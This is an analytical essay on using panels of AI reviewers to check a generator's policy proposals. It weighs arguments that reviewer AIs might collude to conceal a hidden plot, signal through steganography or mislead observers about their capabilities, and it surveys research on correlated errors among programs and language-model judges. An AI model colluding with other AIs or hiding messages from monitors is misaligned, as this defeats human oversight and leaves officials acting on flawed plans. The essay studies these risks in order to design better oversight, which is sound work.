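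A participant in the discussion defended the panel by pointing out that operators would stop using a model they had caught deceiving them, which for the model amounts to death. Each reviewer therefore has a strong reason to tell the truth before another does. This threat deters collusion mainly when the reviewers are fairly independent. On the independent panel, a reviewer that stays silent faces an 86% chance that at least one of the other 19 will report the plot, but if the reviewers always decide alike, it can infer that none of the others will report it either.

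The same participant added that a model answering a question without context can't tell whether it is in training, where a wrong answer would lead to a correction. Weighing each time whether to deceive would also use capacity the model needs to answer correctly, so training would tend to remove the habit. That is plausible for tasks with reliable answers, but few questions in policy review have them.

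### Why people would be left out

None of this explains why the systems would exclude humans in particular. To an AI with its own goals, humanity is one more party with different goals. The participant who had described a zero-sum contest thought an AI might as easily join with people against another AI. Yudkowsky replied that the parties to this kind of bargain must be able to predict one another. The systems could do that, but the official can't work out which of 20 reviewers would keep a promise. An official who could wouldn't need a panel, because it would be simpler to pick or build a single AI known to cooperate.

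This seems too strict for the ministry's purposes. People often make deals with parties whose minds they can't model, by checking what the other side delivers. If the ministry promises a reward for any flaw that a hydrologist can confirm, it only has to check the wells, though the reviewer still has to predict the ministry. The reply is stronger when no human could confirm the flaw, such as the hidden purpose of the exchange.

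*A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* also makes the case without relying on a theory of how perfect reasoners decide. Powerful parties that hate one another often join in exploiting weaker ones, as rival colonial powers did, because they talk to each other faster and more often than to anyone else. In the essay's example, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two such powers off against each other. One power takes the tribe's offer seriously, but the two powers meet many times on other business before the next meeting with the tribe. Each uses the offer to gain an advantage in dealing with the other, its existence becomes common knowledge, and the rival makes a better offer.

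This version is easier to believe, but it fits the pipeline badly. The tribe's plan fails because the two powers meet constantly without the tribe, whereas under blind review the official reads every report and the reviewers read none of each other's. This version needs no strange reasoning, but it does require the reviewers to communicate. The other version avoids that requirement by relying on an untested claim about how perfect reasoners behave. The essay offers steganography as a partial way around the lack of communication. This means hiding messages in ordinary text, for instance through slightly odd phrasing. In a one-way pipeline, only the generator could send such messages to the reviewers, and they could not reply.

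Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of Quora, offered Yudkowsky a human counterexample on Twitter. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers can't casually exterminate everyone else. If so, the comparison applies only where the stronger parties still need the weaker ones or have to fear them. Reviewers that can only write reports about a water plan seem closer to lawyers than to a species with no further use for people.

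Cooperation between AIs could also work in the human's favour. In a comment on *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, a critic objected that AIs partly aligned with human interests would naturally form a coalition, and the others would have to form a rival one. On a panel that lists flaws, a single partly aligned reviewer could be enough to reveal those the others left out. But if training gave every reviewer the same hidden aim, no such coalition would form.

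### Task systems and lasting goals

Drexler also rejected the idea of 20 minds with plans of their own. Drexler wrote that speaking of "superintelligences" treats intelligence as a thing, like a mind, when it is a property, like skill at prediction. A language model trained to predict text can know a great deal about hydrology without wanting anything from a water exchange. Such a reviewer would score zero in every row of the payoff table, so it would gain nothing by hiding the plot. It also wouldn't fear retirement, so the ministry can't count on both indifference and fear of retirement as defences in the same reviewer.

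That reassurance has weakened since 2022. Drexler contrasted text prediction with training that rewards a system for the results of a whole course of action. Developers now also use this second kind of training on language models, to improve their performance on long tasks. A reviewer that writes one report and stops may still have no lasting goal, but the ministry would have to ask how the developer trained it.

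*On heterogeneous objectives* shows more exactly why the training matters. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts a model in small steps to reduce a penalty. Let $B_i$ be the $i$-th plan in training, $f_i$ the reviewer at that point, and $\ell$ the penalty for its review. If the problem is convex, meaning roughly that the penalty forms a single valley with no false bottoms, then for any fixed alternative reviewer $f'$,

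$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell(f_i(B_i), B_i) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \ell(f'(B_i), B_i) + R(T)$$

where $R(T)$ grows more slowly than the number of plans $T$. Suppose the reviewer could have reported the plots in these plans but kept silent. An alternative that reported them would have had a lower penalty on the same plans, and over a long training run the formula leaves no room for a lasting gap of that kind. A reviewer therefore can't accept a worse score now in return for favours later, since the comparison takes the plans as they came. Christiano concluded that collusion stems from a more open-ended search for profitable long-term policies, and that a reviewer trained on single actions shouldn't learn it.

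The guarantee has gaps that matter here. Large neural networks aren't convex, a difficulty Christiano set aside. The penalty for missing a plot can be applied only if somebody knows the plot was there. The formula also covers only the plans in training, so it doesn't rule out a reviewer that behaves differently once the ministry starts using it.

Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems "weak" in this sense can still excel at engineering design, planning and criticising one another's plans, and so could help build defences before the stronger ones arrive. The ministry's problem is smaller, because it needs only reviewers that can notice when a plan counts the same water twice. Such reviewers may well be among the weak systems that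 Yudkowsky conceded might fail to cooperate.

An intermediate view in the same debate is that the risk of collusion depends mainly on the size of the panel. Drexler convinced its proponent that builders can make collusion very unlikely, but only with large ensembles and careful design. In an unconstrained game between two AIs, such as a debate in front of a human judge, the proponent expected the probability of collusion to approach certainty as the systems grew more capable. By that standard, a two-model arrangement such as Microsoft's Critique mode deserves the least trust as models improve.

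### Teaching reviewers about deception

Yudkowsky had a second objection, which would stand even if the reviewers never cooperated. AIs built to expose each other's deceptions have to reason about other minds and treat them as opponents. Yudkowsky would rather build one AI that works only on a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about minds, human or artificial. If the alarm went off, he thought the builders should abandon that line of research, because deleting the thought and carrying on would fail as soon as one such thought escaped detection. He considered even this plan likely to fail, but much safer than a system of AIs spying on each other.

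For the ministry, this is a reason to have reviewers check the plan rather than the generator's motives. A reviewer can find the double counting without asking whether the generator meant to mislead anyone. But reviewers still need to reason about minds to judge how farmers will respond to an offer for their water, or how an exchange might abuse its discretion. Language models were also trained on a large part of everything people have written about lying, so a ministry that buys existing models can't prevent them from learning about it. The ministry can only decide whether to train or instruct them to practise reasoning about it.

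### What present models can show

Several steps in Yudkowsky's argument can be tested on existing models. Researchers can have two models play Christiano's cookie game without communicating and see whether each predicts the other's choice better than a person can. They can plant a clause that benefits AI systems in a policy draft and compare how often reviewers report it with how often they report an equally serious clause that benefits a company. They can also vary the reward for reporting to find out whether the reviewers respond to incentives at all.

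Other steps in the argument concern only systems that reason far better than their overseers, so no present experiment can show whether such systems would all come to reason alike, or whether one could verify another's promise to share the universe. Honest reviews from today's models would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he already allows that weaker systems may fail to cooperate. Unprompted collusion among today's models would be far more informative, because it would mean that the problem starts well below superintelligence. *AGI Ruin* adds that a system that understands its situation can deceive observers through its visible behaviour, including about how capable it is. A ministry that tests its reviewers would have to repeat the tests with each new model, and could put less trust in a good result as the models became more capable.

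## The case that reviewers miss the same flaws without meaning to

Five honest models that never exchange a message could all miss the aquifer simply because it is easy to overlook, leaving the official badly informed. Rewarding informers and banning communication would not prevent this.

Software engineers have faced this problem too. In the late 1970s, some proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, most of them will almost never fail at once, so the system can be very reliable even if each program is mediocre.

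### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The question was practical because Airbus was already running two differently written programs in the wing-flap controls of its A310. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who solve a hard problem separately still tend to make the same mistakes.

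Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

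The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To test for independence, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. If failures are independent, the chances that no program fails on an input, that exactly one does, and that two or more do are

$$P_0 = \prod_{i=1}^{27}(1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{27} \frac{p_i P_0}{1-p_i}, \qquad P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

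*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations ($z = 100.51$), when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

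Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. One of the most experienced programmers, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. The double counting in the farm-water purchase is also the type of error a competent reader makes by reasoning sensibly from incomplete knowledge.

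Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and that engineers who relied on it would overestimate their systems' reliability. Extra versions can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) recount in *Modelling software design diversity* that systems using a majority vote of three programs from the experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

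### The dispute over the experiment

The result angered the method's supporters, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of a casual classroom exercise. The supporters' own later experiment used six programs in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

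About four years after the paper, Knight and Leveson responded publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that three-version systems built from their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported such rates. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

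Their best argument was that counting identical faults does not test independence. Different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input, and many of the faults in their experiment had done so. The same could happen on a review panel. One reviewer might miss the aquifer because it treats water kept off the fields as water saved, while another might accept the generator's figure of 40 million cubic metres without checking it. Comparing their reasoning would reveal no common mistake, yet both would miss the same flaw.

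The reply is convincing on independence. The critics may have been right that stricter methods would reduce shared failures, but they had not run the controlled comparison that could show it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment, giving the original specification to AI agents instead of students. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each programming language and found 426 in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. Since there were only 429 in total, at least 416 of those inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in each of the three languages. Changing the language therefore did almost nothing to stop programs from failing on the same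 inputs. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of programming problems and likewise found that voting gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

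### Why working separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why to expect such results. Their argument requires only that some inputs be harder than others, so it holds even if the programmers have no contact and no common training.

In terms of the ministry's panel, let $\theta$ be the chance that a reviewer, picked at random from all those the ministry might have used, misses a particular flaw. An arithmetic slip may have a low $\theta$ and the aquifer a high one. Suppose the ministry picks two reviewers separately. For any one flaw, whether one of them misses it has no bearing on whether the other does, so both miss it with probability $\theta^2$. The ministry doesn't know which flaw the next plan will contain, so it has to average over all of them. The variance of $\theta$ is by definition $E[\theta^2]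 - (E[\theta])^2$, which gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is the rate of joint misses expected if reviewers missed flaws independently. Variance is never negative, so on average joint misses are at least that common, and they are exactly that common only if every flaw is equally hard to see.

Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing each of the easier 90% of flaws and a 65% chance of missing each of the harder 10%. The average miss rate is 11%, so if their misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss 1.21% of flaws (0.11²). Instead, they both miss 4.45% (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.65²), nearly four times as many. Five reviewers all miss 1.16% of flaws, about 720 times the 0.0016% expected under independence.

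When a reviewer misses a flaw, that is evidence that the flaw is hard to find. Before anyone has reviewed the plan, there is a 10% chance that its flaw is a hard one. If one reviewer misses it, that chance rises to 59%, and the chance that the next reviewer also misses it rises from 11% to 40%, even though the reviewers have not influenced each other.

Reviewers that seldom miss anything can still be far from independent, because independence depends on the spread of $\theta$. Eckhardt and Lee invented a case where a program fails on one input in 5,000 on average. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring a majority-vote system below one failure in a billion, but with the varying difficulty they assumed, it takes 17.

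This should affect how the ministry spends its money. If better models stopped missing the easy flaws, the average miss rate in the example would fall from 11% to 6.5%, but joint misses would fall only from 4.45% to 4.23%. If well records and a hydrology checklist instead cut the miss rate on the hard flaws from 65% to 30%, the average would fall only to 7.5%, but joint misses would fall to 1.1%. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy would make the first improvement look better, even though the second prevents far more joint misses.

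### Reviewers that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the ministry draws all its reviewers from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for reviewers (in their case, programs) built by different methods. If a flaw has difficulty $\theta_A$ for reviewers built by method A and $\theta_B$ for those built by method B, then

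$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two kinds of reviewer tend to find the same flaws hard to spot. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the pair does better than two independent reviewers would.

Say half of all flaws are hydrological and half legal. Reviewer A misses 5% of the hydrological flaws and 35% of the legal ones, and reviewer B does the reverse, so each misses 20% overall. If their misses were independent, two reviewers with that record would both miss 4% of flaws. Two reviewers of type A would both miss 6.25%, while A and B together would miss only 1.75%, because every flaw is easy for one of them to catch. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* derives the same possibility for hardware, so the argument applies beyond programs.

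Real reviewers may never behave like this. The covariance was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's programs. Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance only in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. The more modest benefit is easier to believe. If two methods are equally good on average but differ at all in what they find hard, fewer flaws will get past both reviewers, on average, when they use different methods than when they use the same one.

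The proviso that the reviewers are equally good matters. Suppose A misses 5% of hydrological flaws and 15% of legal ones, while B misses 60% and 40%. A finds legal flaws harder and B finds hydrological ones harder, so their covariance is negative. Together they miss 4.5% of flaws, whereas two reviewers of type A would miss 1.25%. The result also concerns panels in which one objection is enough. Littlewood and colleagues note that when a majority of three decides, one can construct cases in which mixing methods makes the system worse.

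The ministry can't use any of this to predict how its own panel will perform, because the formulas describe averages over many possible panels. It would have to plant flaws and count how many every reviewer misses. By the standard calculation, 99% confidence that the panel misses fewer than one flaw in 1,000 would require about 4,600 planted flaws, each reported by at least one reviewer. For the far higher reliability that aircraft need, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence.

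### False agreement and effective votes

The ministry doesn't need to know the difficulty of every flaw to describe two particular reviewers. Their miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their *error correlation*, $r$, are enough. The error correlation is a number, at most 1, for how far two reviewers' mistakes fall on the same items, and it is 0 when the mistakes are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard definition of correlation to write the rate of false agreement on flawed proposals as

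$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Take reviewers that miss 10% and 5% of flaws. If they are independent, they both miss 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3 they both miss about 2.5%, five times as many. The most they could both miss is 5%, when the weaker reviewer also misses everything that the better one misses. (The correlation is then only 0.69, because reviewers with different miss rates can't make exactly the same mistakes.)

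The formula also shows that choosing a more unusual reviewer can leave the ministry worse off. If it replaces the reviewer that misses 5% with one that misses 15% but has a correlation of only 0.1 with its partner, joint misses rise slightly, to 2.6%. Lower correlation is worth having only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much, a tradeoff Gorbett and colleagues warn about.

For a whole panel, a useful summary is the *effective number of votes*, meaning how many independent reviewers would carry as much information as the actual ones. If $k$ reviewers have an average error correlation of $r$, it is

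$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. If each verdict has variance $v$, the average of $k$ independent verdicts has variance $v/k$. A correlation of $r$ between verdicts multiplies that variance by $1+(k-1)r$, which has the same effect as dividing the number of reviewers by the same factor.

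In the example with easy and hard flaws, the correlation $r$ is 0.33 (the variance of $\theta$, 0.0324, divided by 0.11 × 0.89). Five reviewers are then worth 2.2 independent votes, and twenty are worth 2.7. However many reviewers the ministry hires, they can't be worth more than $1/r$, or about three votes. Real panels may be no better, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language models carried about as much information as two independent ones.

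The formula's ceiling applies only to how precise the panel's average verdict is. When the panel lists flaws, the ministry cares about the chance that every reviewer misses a given flaw. In the example, that chance falls from 1.16% with five reviewers to 0.0018% with twenty, although the effective number of votes barely changes. The extra reviewers help because each has a 35% chance of seeing even a hard flaw, but they would not help with a flaw that none of them could see.

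### Condorcet's jury theorem

The belief that larger panels judge better has a famous mathematical basis. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury that decides by majority. If an odd number $n$ of jurors vote independently and each is right with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{m} q^m (1-q)^{n-m}$$

This probability rises towards certainty as jurors are added two at a time if $q$ is more than one half, and falls towards zero if $q$ is less than one half.

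Reviewers with an average miss rate of 11% seem to satisfy the condition easily. But on the hard tenth of flaws each of them is right only 35% of the time, and for those flaws the theorem runs in reverse. The table shows how often a majority misses a flaw, first if misses are independent and then with the mixture of easy and hard flaws:

| Reviewers | Majority misses, independent | Majority misses, easy and hard flaws |
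|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.36% | 7.84% |
| 5 | 1.12% | 7.75% |
| 7 | 0.39% | 8.02% |
| 21 | 0.0003% | 9.23% |

A panel of five reviewers has the lowest miss rate here, and each further pair raises it. A very large panel would catch every easy flaw and miss every hard one, so its miss rate approaches 10%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their invented cases, where seven program versions were best. They also proved that a majority system fails less often on average than a single program if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail.

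A ministry can't easily check that condition for policy flaws, and the aquifer, which four of five reviewers missed, may well violate it. Far fewer flaws get through if the five reviewers only list what they find than if they vote, because all five miss just 1.16% of flaws, while a majority misses 7.75%.

### Redrafting until the panel approves

The calculations so far concern a single draft. If the generator can try again after each rejection, as in the scheme of Watts and Sokol, shared misses do more damage, because drafting continues until the panel finds no fault.

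Suppose half of the generator's drafts are sound, 45% have a flaw that the panel always catches, and 5% have a hidden flaw that no reviewer can detect. All five reviewers must approve a draft, and because of false alarms, only 59% of drafts with no detectable flaw pass. If the ministry requests a single draft, there is a 3% chance that it gets an approved plan with a hidden flaw, and most of the time it gets no approved plan at all. If the generator keeps writing new drafts until one passes, which takes about three on average, that chance rises to 9.1%. Every flawed plan that the panel approves has a hidden flaw, although only a tenth of the flawed drafts do.

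Redrafting in response to objections may be worse, because a revision can turn a visible flaw into a hidden one. A reviewer might object that the farm-water purchase yields only 27 million cubic metres. The generator could add another source of water, or it could replace the estimate with a higher one from a study that leaves out seepage. Both revisions answer the objection, and a generator that only tries to satisfy reviewers has no reason to prefer the first. Suppose each round repairs a visible flaw 80% of the time, leaves it visible 10% of the time and hides it 10% of the time. After enough rounds, about one in nine of the flaws the panel originally caught will be hidden from it.

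*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) examines a similar problem. Programmers often test two versions of a program by running both on the same inputs and investigating whenever the outputs differ, so they don't need to know the right answer. Popov and Littlewood considered the worst case, in which the versions always give the same wrong output when they fail together. Testing then removes only the failures that occur in one version alone. Each version improves, but the pair is exactly as unreliable as before. In the end the two versions fail on the same inputs and always agree, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

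The UCLA data provide slight evidence of this. Knight and Leveson observed that identical faults made up a much larger share of those found after testing than of those found during it. Two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical, compared with two of the five that later tests uncovered. Five faults are too few to prove anything, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if ordinary testing catches individual slips and misses shared misconceptions.

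Teaching all the reviewers the same lesson has a similar side effect. If the ministry gives them all a checklist based on its past mistakes, each will probably miss less, but what they still miss will tend to be whatever the checklist leaves out. Popov and Littlewood showed that testing versions separately, on different sets of inputs, avoids adding this kind of dependence. But when good tests are hard to write and easy to run, it can be better to use all of them on every version, so a ministry with one good hydrology checklist should probably give it to every reviewer.

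It can better protect itself against redrafting by keeping one reviewer out until the others have approved a plan. The generator then can't adapt its revisions to that reviewer's objections, though any blind spot the reviewer shares with the rest of the panel would remain. The official should also see how many drafts the panel rejected. If a question is so hard that only 5% of drafts are sound and another 5% have hidden flaws, the panel will reject about 16 drafts on average before it approves one, and half of the plans it approves will be flawed.

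## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies make the same mistakes much more often than independent reviewers would. Most measured error correlations are between about 0.25 and 0.6, where 0 means independence. These measurements come mainly from short questions with known answers, so it is less clear how far they apply to reviews of a forty-page water plan.

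### Nine judges, about two votes

In May 2026, Kohli tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each item in the main test was a pair of sentences, and judges had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct.

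On 1,000 of these items, each judge was wrong between 28% and 36% of the time. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Going from five judges to nine raised the number of effective votes only from 1.96 to 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

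To find out what this cost in accuracy, Kohli simulated the same judges making independent mistakes. The first step was to count how often each judge gave each answer when a given label was correct, for example how often it called a pair a contradiction when the right answer was "neither". The counts were separate for items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and mostly disagreed, so that the simulated judges would also do worse on ambiguous items. A program then drew each judge's vote at random from these frequencies and took the majority, 10,000 times per item. The table compares the results with the real panel on the main test and three others:

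| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Real panel right | Best single judge right | Simulated independent panel right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (main test) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs from another collection | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

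The real panel scored 7 to 22 points lower than the simulated one and was never clearly better than its best member. A ministry that wanted to use the best judge instead would need a set of known answers to identify it. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for small models, where the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%.

Weighting the judges' votes helped little, and it cannot correct an item that all nine judges got wrong. One standard method estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others, which can mislead when the judges share errors. On the main test, it did worse than a simple majority (70.7%). Another method gives more weight to judges that did well on items with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any task. A third method, which gives less weight to judges that repeat one another's errors,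 closed 21% of the gap on the chatbot answers but did worse than a simple majority on the explanations.

Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference either. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the error correlation, to 0.46, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The actual rate was 9.1%, several hundred times higher. The ministry's rate would probably differ, because it depends on how many hard items a panel faces. But if all five reviewers approved the farm-water purchase, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than five independent approvals.

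### When both are wrong, do they give the same answer?

If two reviewers are both wrong about the purchase, but one estimates that it will yield 40 million cubic metres and the other 50 million, an official would notice the disagreement. If both give the same wrong estimate of 40 million, the second report looks like confirmation of the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. It used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's HELM with 71. On HELM, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%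 at random.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. They also did so more often if both were more accurate. On HELM, agreement rose by about 13 percentage points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but by only two when they came from the same company. On the Hugging Face data, the increases were about five points for accuracy and about seven for coming from the same company.

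The same paper also tested a task closer to everyday judgement: 20 models rated how well 60 applicants' résumés fitted 30 jobs. The models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated, at roughly 0.65, so when one model underrated an applicant, others tended to do the same. In a simulation where 20 employers each used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

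### More capable models are more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity, which corrects for accuracy. Two very good models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

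Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on 52% of questions, with both right on 49% and both picking the same wrong option on 3%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement.

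The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Shared mistakes can produce this preference, because a reviewer that would itself have counted the aquifer's water twice has no basis for flagging the same error in the generator's proposal.

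More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The link between accuracy and similarity was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

A panel can improve even as its members' errors become more correlated. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws with an error correlation of 0.3, and their successors each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.5. The share of flaws that both reviewers miss falls from 8.8% to 5.5%. However, the second reviewer adds less, catching 45% of the flaws the first one misses, down from 56% in the older pair.

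### Forecasts of real events

Models' errors were even more correlated in a study of forecasting than in the tests described so far. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so three models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. On 27% of the questions, all three models were so confident and correct that they may have seen the outcome in training, but leaving those questions out barely changed the correlation. The paper cites an earlier study that put the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

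This comparison is much weaker than it looks. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All the models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which is enough to make them correlated. Two people who know nothing about the events could guess separately, with guesses that average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, higher than the models' 0.77. The models' correlation does mean that averaging the three gains little, but part of the reason may be that nobody could have foreseen some of the outcomes. The human figure also comes from other questions, so it doesn't show how the Metaculus forecasters would have scored on these.

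Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had reached human forecasts. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the website's combined human forecast moved towards the models' predictions, but it also moved towards what happened. After accounting for that, the analysis found no clear influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

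Before ChatGPT existed, the human forecasters already tended to overestimate events in the same categories as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five categories of question. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, an official at the ministry could share a blind spot with all five reviewers without ever having used them.

### Hard questions, ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

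Some questions are simply harder than others, and that alone makes errors coincide, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies didn't allow for this properly. Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and the one on the leaderboards. The researchers reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which gives the chance that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly as

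$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters on it, and $\Phi$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. Any correlation left after fitting this formula is more than ability and difficulty can explain. On HELM, most of it disappeared, and some pairs of models even became slightly less alike than independent ones. On the Hugging Face data it shrank, but some remained.

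This doesn't prove that the HELM models are independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' mistakes. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, it classed the questions those models all missed as hard and detected no special similarity between them. The similarity appeared only after they added models from other companies. They could not determine whether the full set of HELM models is independent or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity. On the Hugging Face data, the remaining pattern matched who had built the models, so they concluded that some of the similarity there is real.

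If two reviewers both miss the aquifer, they are equally unhelpful to the official whether it was hard to spot or they shared training data, but the cause affects what the ministry should do. Another company's model may well catch a mistake that comes from training, while a problem that is hard for every model requires better information or a human specialist.

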